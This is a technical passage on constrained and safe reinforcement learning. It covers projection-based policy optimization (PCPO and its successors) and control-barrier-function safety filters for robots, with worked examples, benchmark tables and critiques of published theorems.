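The number of policy updates their method needs grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is now the target error, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many updates. For large problems, their result covers log-linear policies, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and it requires those features to be very accurate. Their comparison includes earlier final-policy guarantees that go beyond log-linear policies, but these all assume that every change to the parameters changes the policy. That assumption fails for any network with a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, because changing the unit's incoming weights does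 not change the policy.

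## Projecting the policy during training

Training changes a network's weights, and the set of safe weights is usually not convex. Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore replaces the safe set with a half-space at every update. This makes the projection easy to compute, but the resulting policy can be unsafe if the half-space approximates the safe set poorly.

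### The two steps of PCPO

Each update starts from the current policy πₖ and a batch of its recorded runs. The first step is to find the policy with the highest estimated reward, ignoring safety, among those whose KL divergence from πₖ, averaged over the states πₖ visits, is at most a small number δ. The search is limited to this set, called the trust region, because estimates based on πₖ's runs become unreliable for policies that behave very differently. This step alone is an older algorithm called trust region policy optimization (TRPO).

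The second step projects the result onto the cost limit, which requires an estimate of the new policy's cost. The cost advantage A(s, a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s once, compared with following πₖ there, if the robot follows πₖ from then on. For any policy π,

J(π) = J(πₖ) + E[A(s, a)]/(1 − γ)

where the average is over the states that π visits and the actions it takes there. Nobody has run π yet, so PCPO averages over the states that πₖ visited instead. If μₖ(s) is the discounted share of time that πₖ spends in state s, the surrogate constraint is

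J(πₖ) + Σₛ μₖ(s) Σₐ π(a | s) A(s, a)/(1 − γ) ≤ d

The paper's main text leaves out the factor 1/(1 − γ), though its appendix includes it. In most of the experiments γ was 0.995, which makes the factor 200, so anyone implementing the formula should check how their code scales the advantages.

PCPO's convexity comes from this freezing of the visited states. It removes the products of probabilities from the true cost. The left-hand side is then a weighted sum of the probabilities π(a | s), so the surrogate constraint defines a half-space. In the canister problem, suppose the current policy picks up the canister with probability p₀ and opens it with probability q₀. The surrogate estimate of the harm from a new policy (p, q) is

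p₀q₀ + q₀(p − p₀) + p₀(q − q₀)

The true harm is pq, which differs from the estimate by (p − p₀)(q − q₀), so the estimate is exact if only one of the two probabilities changes.

A network's probabilities are not linear in its weights θ, so PCPO makes a second approximation and replaces the surrogate constraint with its tangent at the current weights θₖ. Write a for the gradient of the estimated cost and b = J(πₖ) − d for the current violation, which is negative if the policy is safe. The constraint becomes a·(θ − θₖ) + b ≤ 0, a half-space in the weights. PCPO also replaces the estimated reward by its tangent, with gradient g, and the KL divergence by a quadratic, ½(θ − θₖ)·H(θ − θₖ). H is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the action probabilities. The whole update then has a closed form:

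θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ηH⁻¹g − max(0, (η a·H⁻¹g + b)/(a·L⁻¹a)) L⁻¹a

with η = √(2δ/(g·H⁻¹g)). The term ηH⁻¹g is the reward step, and the rest is the half-space projection given earlier. L is the identity matrix for Euclidean projection and H for an approximate KL projection.

### Euclidean against KL projection

The choice of L can decide whether an update helps at all. Take a network with two weights, reward gradient g = (1, 10) and cost gradient a = (1, 1), whose policy is exactly at the cost limit. Let H have 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second weight has much more influence on behaviour. With δ = 0.0001, the value that Yang and colleagues used, the results are:

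| Update | Change in weights | Change in reward | Change in cost | Approximate KL from current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward step only | (0.100, 0.010) | +0.20 | +0.11 | 0.0001 |
| With Euclidean projection | (0.045, −0.045) | −0.41 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| With KL projection | (−0.009, 0.009) | +0.08 | 0 | 0.00004 |

Both projections bring the policy back within the cost limit. The Euclidean projection splits the correction equally between the weights, although the second weight affects the reward far more. The resulting update lowers the reward and exceeds the trust-region limit by a factor of ten.

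The example contradicts a theorem in which Yang and colleagues state that Euclidean PCPO improves the objective at each update if the objective is smooth, the step is small enough and no eigenvalue of H exceeds 1. The example has a linear reward and eigenvalues of 0.01 and 1, so it meets these conditions and the theorem is false as stated. The proof treats H⁻¹ as if it rescaled every direction by the same amount. This objection does not apply to their corresponding inequality for KL projection.

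The two versions also generally stop at different policies. KL projection stops at the boundary when g points in the same direction as a, so any small change that raises reward also raises cost. This is the usual first-order condition for a constrained optimum. Euclidean projection stops when H⁻¹g points in the same direction as a.

KL projection uses the inverse of H, however, and H has a row and a column for every weight, so inverting it is infeasible for a large network. PCPO instead approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹a with ten iterations of the conjugate gradient method. If the approximation of H⁻¹a is poor, the correction goes in the wrong direction. The Euclidean correction doesn't have this problem because it needs only a.

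### How far to trust the tangent

The convergence theorem assumes that the constraint set is closed and convex. Yang and colleagues concede that the real constraint set is "maybe non-convex", but argue that a small δ makes the linear approximation accurate enough. Each approximation is a half-space, which is convex, but PCPO builds a new one at every update, whereas the theorem covers repeated projection onto one fixed set. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that PCPO converges, even with KL projection, and the argument for safety depends on the steps being small.

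Smaller steps make the tangent a more accurate approximation of the constraint. *CSPO* gives the standard bound. If the gradient of the constraint changes by at most M per unit of distance, the tangent's error after a step of length t is at most Mt²/2, so halving the step cuts the bound to a quarter. But the bound limits only the size of the error, which could make the policy either less safe or more cautious than intended.

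Suppose the safe set is convex, such as the disc x² + y² ≤ 1. The tangent half-space at (1, 0) is x ≤ 1, which contains the whole disc but also many unsafe points, such as (1, 0.1), where x² + y² = 1.01. Whenever a projection onto the tangent half-space is active, x² + y² at the new point exceeds 1 by exactly the squared length of the update. If the reward keeps pushing the policy around the edge, every new policy is slightly unsafe.

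The canister limit pq ≤ 0.2 has a safe set that is not convex. At the boundary point (0.447, 0.447), the tangent half-space is p + q ≤ 0.894. Two non-negative numbers with a given sum have their largest product when they are equal, so every policy in this half-space has pq ≤ 0.2 and is therefore safe. The tangent constraint is stricter than the canister limit here, because it excludes some safe policies, such as (1, 0.1).

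So convexity of the true safe set does not protect against linearisation error, and in these two examples the tangent is safe only for the non-convex set. The true cost is higher than the tangent predicts if the cost curves upwards along the step, and lower if it curves downwards.

The reassuring canister result also depends on where the tangent is taken. PCPO linearises at the current policy, which may be well inside the limit. From (0.3, 0.3), the surrogate allows both probabilities to rise to 0.483, where it estimates the harm as 0.2 but the true harm is 0.234. If each probability rose by only 0.01, the error would be 0.0001.

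However, δ limits only the reward step. If the policy already violates the constraint, the length of the projection depends on the size of the violation and can be large however small δ is. For example, one Euclidean projection in the probabilities moves the policy (1, 1), which always picks up and opens the canister, to (0.6, 0.6), where the estimated harm is 0.2 but the true harm is 0.36. Two further projections reduce the true harm to 0.218 and then 0.2004. An advantage of linearisation here is that the repeated projections are not sensitive to small changes in the starting policy, because they approach a point midway between the two safe policies nearest to (1, 1), whereas the exact projection gives one of the two.

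Small steps do not remove sampling error either. PCPO estimates b from a finite batch of runs, and an error in b moves the boundary by the same amount regardless of step size. Yang and colleagues tested this by cutting the batch to 500 samples per update, 1% of its usual size. Reward and cost fluctuated more, but PCPO still did better than its main competitor.

### When the trust region misses the constraint

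That competitor was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. CPO combines PCPO's two steps into one by maximizing the estimated reward over policies that are in the trust region and satisfy the linearized cost limit. If no policy meets both conditions, the problem has no solution.

When the current policy violates the constraint by b, CPO's update is infeasible only if b is larger than √(2δ a·H⁻¹a), the largest possible reduction in linearised cost within the trust region. Yang and colleagues' statement that the update becomes infeasible when the current policy violates the constraint is therefore too strong. In the two-weight example the threshold is about 0.14, so CPO still has an update if the policy exceeds the limit by 0.1, but not if it exceeds it by 0.5.

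In the infeasible case, CPO switches to a recovery step that uses the whole trust region to reduce cost and ignores the reward until the two sets meet again. PCPO doesn't need a recovery step, because a half-space always has a nearest point as long as a is not zero, but in this case that point lies outside the trust region. For a violation of 0.5 in the two-weight example, the KL version moves about thirteen times as far as δ allows, where the tangent approximation is least accurate. CPO also runs a line search that shortens the step until the estimated cost and KL divergence are acceptable, while PCPO has no equivalent check.

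*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, called FCPO, which allows constraint violations but subtracts σ times the total violation from the reward. If σ is at least as large as the largest multiplier of the original problem, the penalized problem has the same optimum as the original and has a solution from any starting policy. The paper proves that the violation never increases, but only for an idealized version with explicit error terms. Those terms can make the steps very small, so the practical version replaces them with a trust region, and the paper's bound for that version allows violations.

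### PCPO's own experiments

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four simulated tasks. One is Gather, the task with the green apples and red fruit. In Circle, the agent earns reward for moving around a wide circle but has to stay in a smaller safe region. They ran both tasks with a point mass and with a four-legged "ant". In Grid, the policy controls traffic lights, which may stay red for at most seven seconds at a time. In Bottleneck, it steers autonomous vehicles through a merge and has to keep human drivers from being slowed for more than ten seconds. The policy networks were small, with at most 64 units per layer, and each result came from five runs.

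Across the tasks, PCPO violated the constraint 3.5 times less than CPO and earned about 15% more reward. On the point-mass tasks, it violated the constraint 66 times less on Circle and 15 times less on Gather for the same improvement in reward. When these tasks had a limit of zero and a smaller safe area, only the KL version satisfied the constraint with a high reward. The Euclidean version's cost varied widely on Circle, and it settled on a poor policy on Gather. On the larger tasks, the Euclidean version satisfied the constraints better, but its reward fluctuated more on several of them. This is consistent with the geometry, since the Euclidean correction can undo the reward step but doesn't depend on an accurate H⁻¹a.

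The paper gives two explanations for the extra violations in the traffic tasks. In the main text, the researchers attribute the results on Grid and Bottleneck to complex behaviour and a non-convex constraint set. On Grid, the KL version violated the constraint more than TRPO, which does not take the constraint into account. In the appendix, the researchers attribute this to the Fisher matrix, whose largest eigenvalue was so much bigger than its smallest that ten conjugate gradient iterations gave a poor estimate of H⁻¹a. Doubling the iterations reduced both the numerical error and the violation.

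The numerical explanation has better support for Grid, since the researchers changed the suspected cause and the violation fell. They report no comparable test of non-convexity, and no test of either explanation on Bottleneck. The cost limit of zero in both traffic tasks may also contribute to the violations. If costs can't be negative, a zero-cost policy is at the minimum of the cost function, so the gradient a approaches zero as the policy approaches that minimum. For a cost that is quadratic near its minimum, each linearised projection closes only half of the remaining distance.

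### Keeping the policy safe without an exact projection

Later methods keep PCPO's aim but handle the half-space in different ways. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) presents CUP, which also improves the policy and then projects it. Yang, Ji and colleagues object that PCPO and CPO lack a theory of the gap between the real constraint and its convex approximation. CUP leaves both the improvement and projection problems non-convex and solves them with the gradient-based optimizers ordinarily used to train neural networks, so it needs neither a tangent half-space nor a Fisher matrix. But gradient descent on a non-convex projection problem can stop at a policy that isn't the nearest safe one. CUP's error bound also generally grows with the number of states, so it is uninformative for robots with continuous states.

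Milosevic and colleagues change the trust region instead, in a method called C-TRPO. They add a barrier to the divergence that measures how far a new policy is from the current one. Let m be the margin by which the current policy is under the cost limit, and m′ the margin of the new policy. With a logarithmic barrier the extra term is

β(m/m′ − 1 − ln(m/m′))

where β sets its strength. The term is 0.31β if the margin halves and 6.7β if it shrinks to a tenth, and it grows without bound as the new policy approaches the limit. So a trust region of any finite size around a strictly safe policy contains only safe policies. There is nothing to project, whatever the shape of the safe set in weight space.

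That guarantee holds only for the exact version. m′ is unknown until the new policy runs, so the practical algorithm estimates it from frozen states, as PCPO does. The algorithm also reverses the order of the two policies in the divergence, and the experiments replace the logarithmic barrier with the function x ln x. With these two changes, the extra term rises to βm at the limit rather than to infinity, so a separate rule has to exclude policies whose estimated cost is too high.

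The resulting update is close to TRPO with the matrix H + (β/m)aaᵀ in place of H. As the margin shrinks, steps that change the cost are penalized more heavily, so the policy tends to move along the boundary instead of across it. If an estimation error carries the policy across anyway, the algorithm minimizes cost until it falls below 80% of the limit. This buffer doesn't seem to be the main source of the improvement, since in tests C-TRPO without it accumulated less violation than CPO with it.

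*CSPO* stays closest to PCPO's projection. Writing v for the violation and ∇v for its gradient, the Euclidean step to the linearised boundary is −v∇v/|∇v|². CSPO takes a fraction α of this step by adding a penalty, (α/2)v²/|∇v|², with the denominator held fixed during each update. The penalty is active only when the policy is unsafe, and it supplements an ordinary cost multiplier that changes more slowly. Dividing by |∇v|² prevents overshoot where the cost changes steeply and speeds up recovery where it changes slowly. An update is guaranteed to reduce the violation only if the violation is large enough to outweigh the effect of the reward. The fraction α also needed some tuning, and was set to 0.85 for the locomotion tasks and 0.3 for navigation.

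*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) instead projects the direction of the update. When the direction that raises reward would also raise risk, the method removes the part that conflicts, and it adjusts the risk-reducing direction in the same way. Directions that don't raise risk to first order form a half-space that includes zero, so this projection always exists. With exact gradients and a short enough step, every update made when the two directions conflict raises reward and lowers risk. The policy becomes safer gradually, so the next policy is not guaranteed to be safe.

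### How PCPO compares now

*CSPO* compares methods on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated control tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per method. The first three tasks below reward a simulated body for travelling quickly and charge a cost for excessive speed. PointGoal rewards reaching a target without entering hazardous areas. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

| Task | PCPO | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
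|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,729 / 18.5 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 4,706 / 14.7 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
| Hopper | 1,113 / 22.5 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| PointGoal | 19.8 / 27.1 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

PCPO met the limit on the three speed tasks and missed it on PointGoal. It earned between 57% and 88% of CPO's reward, so the 15% advantage in the original paper did not carry over to these tasks. CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks in the full comparison, but on HalfCheetah it earned a reward of 2,008, while C-TRPO earned 2,749 and also met the limit.

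Milosevic and colleagues had compared the methods on eight tasks a year earlier and got similar rewards for PCPO, including 1,710 on Ant and 4,632 on Humanoid. They also measured cost regret, the total amount by which a policy exceeds the limit during training. PCPO had lower cost regret than CPO on all four speed tasks, by a factor of about fourteen on HalfCheetah, but on only one of the four navigation tasks. The original finding that PCPO violates constraints less than CPO therefore still holds for some kinds of task, but PCPO generally earns a lower reward.

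C-TRPO had a lower cost regret than PCPO on five of the eight tasks and usually a much higher reward. However, because of the approximations, its theoretical safety did not hold on every task. In the later comparison by *CSPO*, it ended at a cost of 34.8 on CarButton, 28.3 on CarGoal and 28.9 on PointButton, all above the limit of 25.

Sun and colleagues describe projection methods as excessively conservative, which fits PCPO's low rewards on the speed tasks, but they did not test PCPO themselves. FCPO met the cost limit of 25 on six of their eight tasks and exceeded it on PointGoal and CarGoal, with costs of 29.8 and 31.4. Their comparison is weaker evidence than the other two because it uses models trained with a single random seed. They also report identical rewards, costs and standard deviations for CPO and another method on one task, which is probably a copying error.

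### Copying a projected policy into a network

PCPO changes the weights directly, which requires the tangent approximation. The alternative is to compute a safer policy state by state, without a network, and then train the network to imitate it. This avoids linearising in the weights, and the KL projection has the simple form derived earlier. But the robot runs the trained network, which may not be safe even if the policy it imitates is.

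Projection puts an unsafe policy exactly on the constraint boundary. If the network copies the projected policy with any error that raises the cost, it breaks the limit, so some margin is needed. For strict prohibitions, even a small error can matter. If the projected policy never takes a forbidden action but the network takes it with probability 0.001 per step, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 63%. A softmax network can't output an exact zero, so a separate mechanism has to remove the forbidden action.

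Copying errors also take the robot into states where the network has no examples to imitate. Suppose the projected policy never picks up a canister, so its runs don't show what to do while holding one. If the network mistakenly picks one up 5% of the time and happens to open whatever it holds, the expected harm is 0.05, although the original policy causes none.

The measure of imitation error also matters if the network can't represent the projected policy. Training on examples of the projected policy normally minimizes the KL divergence with that policy as the first argument. If the network outputs a bell curve, this matches the mean and variance of the examples, so the robot that should pass left or right of the post heads straight at it. If the arguments are reversed and the left and right peaks are far enough apart, the best fit is close to one peak, so the robot avoids the post but passes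 it on only one side.

Some recent methods train the network to copy a policy that is closer to the safe set than the current one, but not necessarily inside it. Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) take this approach in *SafeMPO*. They prove that such incremental methods converge to the safe set, and report that training is more stable, especially early on, before the policy has learned where the boundary is. Even their simplest algorithm matched or beat carefully tuned competitors.

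In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) do something similar for individual actions. When a learned cost estimate marks an action as unsafe, they sample random changes to it and choose the one that best combines small size with low predicted violation. They use the changed action only as a training target, and the robot still carries out the network's own action. They chose this over exact projection because a projection may have no solution and computing it repeatedly takes a lot of computation.

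Smaller changes to the policy are probably easier to clone, but they let more cloning error accumulate. Suppose each update closes a tenth of the distance to the safe set and cloning then adds an error of at most e. The distance can settle as high as 10e, where a tenth of the distance equals the new error. An exact projection followed by the same cloning error would leave the policy at most e away. The gradual method therefore gives a better bound only if its smaller changes reduce the cloning error by more than a factor of ten.

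## Projecting actions at run time

A network trained to imitate a safe policy can still output an unsafe action. A safety filter catches such actions at run time. It sits between the policy and the motors, checks each proposed action, and replaces an unsafe one with a nearby safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write this as a small optimisation. If the policy proposes action u in state x, the filter returns the action v that

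minimises ½|v − u|² subject to v ∈ U(x)

where U(x) is the set of safe actions in state x. An action belongs to U(x) only if the robot can stay safe indefinitely afterwards, so avoiding a collision on the next step is not enough. For example, a robot must not reach a speed from which it can't brake before the next wall.

This projection is much smaller than the ones used in training, because an action is usually a short list of numbers and a network has thousands of weights or more. It also enforces the constraint in every state, while an expected-cost limit restricts only the average. Finding U(x) is the difficult part.

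### Control barrier functions

A common way to find safe actions starts from a function h(x) that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe states. For the one-metre circle around the post, h(x) = |x|² − 1 will do. Suppose the state changes according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f is the drift, meaning the motion that happens without any action, and g describes how the action changes the motion. Then h is a control barrier function if every safe state has some action u that satisfies

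∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first term is the rate at which h changes, so the robot may approach the boundary, but only slowly when it is close. With α(h) = ah for a positive number a, h can fall no faster than exponentially, so it never becomes negative.

*When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes the condition as a single linear constraint on the action at each state. The robot has already measured x when the filter runs, so every quantity except u is known, and u enters linearly. The allowed actions therefore form a half-space, and the projection formula given earlier applies, whatever the shape of the set of safe positions.

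Suppose the action is the robot's velocity, so that f is zero, and let α(h) = h. At (0, 2), two metres north of the post, h is 3 and its gradient is (0, 4). The condition becomes 4u₂ + 3 ≥ 0, where u₂ is the northward speed, so the robot may drive south at up to 0.75 metres per second. If the policy proposes the velocity (0.5, −2), the filter changes it to (0.5, −0.75).

The allowed actions form a half-space because the action enters the dynamics linearly. Suppose the robot instead chooses a speed and a compass heading, and is allowed to drive due south at 0.75 metres per second or due east at 5. The action halfway between these is south-east at 2.875 metres per second, which is not allowed because it approaches the post at about 2 metres per second.

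Another complication is that many robots control acceleration rather than velocity, so the action does not appear in the first rate of change of h. Choi and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to constrain a later derivative. Writing h′ and h″ for the first and second rates of change over time, the condition becomes

h″ + k₂h′ + k₁h ≥ 0

with suitable positive constants k₁ and k₂. This is still linear in the action, but the guarantee now covers only starting states in which the robot isn't already approaching the boundary too fast.

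Real controllers also hold each action for a short time, whereas the condition guarantees safety in continuous time. A robot that must stay inside a disc can therefore end up slightly outside when it moves along the edge. This is the same tangent error as in PCPO, and a faster control rate reduces it.

### How a filtered robot gets stuck

If the set of safe positions is non-convex, the filter can still solve a convex problem at every step, but the non-convexity affects the robot's behaviour over time. The filter compares only the actions available now, so it cannot plan a route around an obstacle. If a policy drives the robot straight towards a goal behind the post, the filter removes the motion towards the post, and the robot may stop.

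*Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (Notomista and Saveriano, 2021) gives an example with one obstacle, a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 3). The goal is at (0, 0), and the robot's unfiltered velocity at (x, y) is (−6x, −y), which leads to the goal from any starting point. At (0, 4), the top of the disc, the unfiltered velocity is (0, −4), which points straight at the disc's centre. The filter cancels all of this velocity, so the robot stops there, four metres from the goal.

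One might expect a small disturbance to free the robot, but here it doesn't. At an angle φ from the top of the disc, the filter cancels the motion into the disc and leaves the motion along its edge. The speed along the edge, measured away from the top, is

(3 − 5 cos φ) sin φ

This is negative when cos φ is greater than 0.6, so a robot within about 53 degrees of the top slides back to (0, 4). The sideways pull is also strong enough to bring many robots there. If the filter does not act earlier, a robot that starts at (5, 10) is only about two centimetres from the centre line when it reaches y = 4.

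The trap depends on the dynamics as well as the obstacle. If the unfiltered velocity were (−x, −y), the speed along the edge would be 3 sin φ, directed away from the top. The robot would stop only if it arrived exactly in line with the goal and the centre of the disc. If the sideways pull has strength k instead of 6, the trap is stable when k is greater than 4.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that, in general, the filter creates such traps, or unwanted resting points, only on the boundary of the safe set, where its correction exactly cancels the unfiltered motion. Changing α, which sets how cautious the filter is, neither moves nor removes these points.

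For motion in a plane, they also count the unwanted resting points, assuming that each is either stable or a saddle. A saddle attracts the robot only from a thin curve of starting positions. A single bounded obstacle produces one more saddle than stable points, so the total is odd. The disc at (0, 3) has a stable point at (0, 4) and saddles at (0.8, 3.6) and (−0.8, 3.6). No continuous controller can guide the robot safely around a bounded obstacle to its goal from every starting position, so the best realistic outcome is a single saddle.

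A convex safe set doesn't rule out traps either. In one example from Mestres and colleagues, a robot has to stay inside a disc of radius √10 centred on (0, 2), with its goal at (0, 0). The unfiltered controller reaches the goal from everywhere but sometimes leaves the disc on the way. At (3, 3), on the edge of the disc, its velocity is (9, 3), which points directly out of the disc. The filter cancels this velocity, and (3, 3) becomes a stable resting point even though the straight line from there to the goal is safe.

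Replacing the unfiltered controller sometimes helps in such cases. Mestres and colleagues construct a system with one actuator and a curved obstacle in which the same stable trap exists for every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal. In the favourable case, the safe set consists of all states below some level of a quantity that the unfiltered controller always reduces. The controller then keeps the system in the set, so the filter never acts.

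Other designs combine progress and safety in one optimisation. They require the action to reduce some measure of distance to the goal, with a slack variable that relaxes this requirement when it conflicts with safety. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, show that this can produce unwanted resting points both inside the safe set and on its boundary. Their modified version eliminates all the interior ones and one type of boundary point. It also makes the goal locally stable, so a robot that starts close enough will reach it.

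Notomista and Saveriano go further by using the shapes of the obstacles. They map the robot's surroundings to a simpler world in which every obstacle is a ball. The balls there move and shrink to avoid the robot, and the method translates the result back into a real motion. They prove that the robot can get stuck only from a set of configurations with measure zero, and they demonstrated the method in simulation and on a real robot. However, the filter is less local because the mapping has to account for every obstacle.

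### Trajectories that diverge or circle

A filter can also keep its constraint satisfied while another part of the state grows without limit. Suppose a cart has position p and speed s, its action is an acceleration, and the constraint is s ≥ p − 1. The safe set is a half-space, and a cart at rest at p = 0 is safe. But at p = 2 the speed must be at least 1, so the cart moves forward, which raises the required speed further. From there, the cart's position increases without limit under any controller that satisfies the constraint.

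The constraint is artificial, but Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear system with fewer actuators than state variables has some safe set with this problem. If the safe set's boundary is bounded, a steep enough α keeps the trajectories bounded.

Choi and colleagues explain the divergence by separating h from the rest of the state. In the cart example, h = s − p + 1, so the position changes at the rate p − 1 + h. The filter keeps h non-negative, which means h can only push the cart forward, so nothing can bring the cart back once p is greater than 1. They propose testing whether a non-negative input such as h can stabilise the remaining state variables. They prove that if it can, and some further conditions hold, the whole state stays bounded. They warn that a filter designed without this check can be dangerous, because the divergence would not occur without the filter.

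Finally, a filtered system can repeat the same loop forever. Mestres and colleagues show that a steep enough linear α prevents this in a plane if the unsafe set has finitely many separate pieces. They also give a counterexample in three dimensions, where the goal is the origin and the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred on (2, 0, 0). The unfiltered motion spirals towards the goal, but one filtered trajectory circles forever on the surface of the ball, in the plane where the first coordinate is 2.4.

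This circle is unlikely to matter in practice because it is unstable. The calculation used for the disc shows that a small push outwards along the surface lets the robot slip round the ball, while a small push inwards sends it to (3, 0, 0), on the far side of the ball from the goal. That resting point is stable, so the ordinary trap is the more serious problem here too.

### Training a policy behind a filter

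Adding a filter only after training can make a policy perform badly, because the policy may rely on actions the filter blocks. Engineers therefore often include the filter during training. But projection discards information the policy could learn from. In the earlier example, the filter changes both (0.5, −2) and (0.5, −10) to (0.5, −0.75). The robot moves the same way and earns the same reward in both cases, so the policy cannot use the reward to learn that (0.5, −2) was closer to being safe.

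When the safe action set is convex, all the unsafe actions along a line perpendicular to its boundary project to the same point. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It makes the derivative of the projection zero in the perpendicular direction. At a corner of the set, the derivative can be zero in every direction, and the learning algorithm then gets no gradient from the filtered action.

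One way to train a policy with a filter is to treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm receives the proposed action and the resulting reward. Another is to make the filter the last layer of the policy network and compute gradients through it. The best achievable reward is the same with both methods, but the policy can learn differently.

Whether it matters if the filter is in the environment or in the policy depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms sample actions at random and estimate only the value of each state. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both placements produce identical updates for these algorithms. Algorithms with deterministic policies train a critic, a network that estimates the long-run reward of each action. If the filter is in the environment, a perfect critic would be flat in the perpendicular direction, but a real critic is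 imperfect and may still have a useful slope there. If the filter is in the policy, the projection removes the perpendicular part of the gradient however accurate the critic is.

The researchers tested both approaches on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, navigating around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They also tested three remedies:

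- A reward penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and filtered actions.
- A distance loss adds the same quantity directly to the policy's training loss.
- A penalty critic, which Markgraf and colleagues introduced, predicts future penalties as well as the current one.

The table gives the mean returns for the deterministic algorithm, TD3. Higher (less negative) returns are better. The result for each remedy uses the best of four penalty weights.

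| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse than putting it in the environment on three of the four tasks, and some of those runs failed to converge. With the right remedy, it did as well or better. This comparison somewhat overstates the remedies' benefit, because the researchers chose the best weight after seeing the results and the runs varied a lot. On the quadrotor, the two best scores differ by 1.5 but have standard deviations above 10.

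When the filter was part of the policy, the best remedy depended on the task. The distance loss can only push an action to the boundary of the safe set, whereas the penalty critic can push it into the interior. The distance loss worked better for navigation, where the best route passes close to obstacles, and the penalty critic worked better on the other three tasks. Differentiating through the filter took about 4 to 12 times as much computing time as treating the filter as part of the environment.

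A penalty can also reduce interventions without improving the policy. On the building task, a reward penalty with a weight of 1 reduced interventions from 17 per episode to zero, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the navigation task, a weight of 2 made the return worse and increased interventions from 84 to 97. So the number of interventions alone is not a good measure of the policy.

Markgraf and colleagues report that Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig found in hardware experiments with quadrotors that agents trained with proportional penalties often outperformed those trained with constant penalties or none. This gives some support for using a proportional reward penalty, but it doesn't test whether the filter should be in the policy or in the environment.

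In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) studied the same loss of information for policies that learn from gradients computed through a simulator. They modified the gradient of the projection and also tested an alternative that rescales actions along rays from the centre of the safe set. On three simulated control tasks, training with these safeguards performed at least as well as training without them.

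### Is a convex safe action set a mild assumption?

Markgraf and colleagues assume that U(x) is convex, which makes the projection unique. They call this a mild assumption because engineers commonly build safe sets as convex inner approximations, which are simpler sets that lie entirely inside the true ones.

Some filters satisfy the convexity assumption exactly. When the action enters a barrier condition linearly, the safe actions form a half-space. In the pendulum, quadrotor and building tasks, an action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in a convex set of safe states. If the next state depends linearly on the action, the set of safe actions is also convex.

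Obstacles are harder. Suppose a robot is due south of a post and chooses its next position directly. It could pass on the left or on the right, but no convex safe set contains positions level with the post on both sides, so the person or program that builds the set has to pick a side. If a program rebuilds the set at every step and picks whichever side looks larger, a tiny change in the robot's position can flip the choice and make the filtered action jump, as in the disc example. This can happen even though each projection is onto a convex set, because the nonexpansive property limits the change in the filtered action only when the set stays fixed.

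An inner approximation can also be empty even when a safe action exists. Walter and colleagues note that engineers often use a larger set that contains every state an action could lead to. This makes the safe action set smaller than it needs to be, and keeping it non-empty requires tight enclosures, which are still a research problem for complex systems. Checking whether one set lies inside another can also take a lot of computation. For zonotopes, a family of convex polytopes, the exact check is co-NP-complete, so both groups use a faster test that may reject some safe actions.

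So the assumption is mild if the only goals are a unique projection and a safe result, but not if the robot also has to move smoothly past obstacles or always have an action available. The volume lost to such approximations is a separate problem, discussed later.

### When no safe action exists

If U(x) is empty, the projection has no solution, and something else has to control the robot. This can happen because the actuators are too weak. Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall, drives towards it at speed s, and can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, the barrier condition for acceleration is

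u ≤ d − 2s

where u is the acceleration towards the wall. At 5 metres and 3 metres per second, the condition requires u ≤ −1, so full braking just satisfies it. But after a tenth of a second of full braking, the robot is 4.705 metres away at 2.9 metres per second, and the condition requires u ≤ −1.095. The brakes can't do that, so the set of allowed actions is empty. Yet the robot is not in danger, because full braking would still stop it half a metre from the wall. The set is empty because the barrier function ignores the limit on the brakes.

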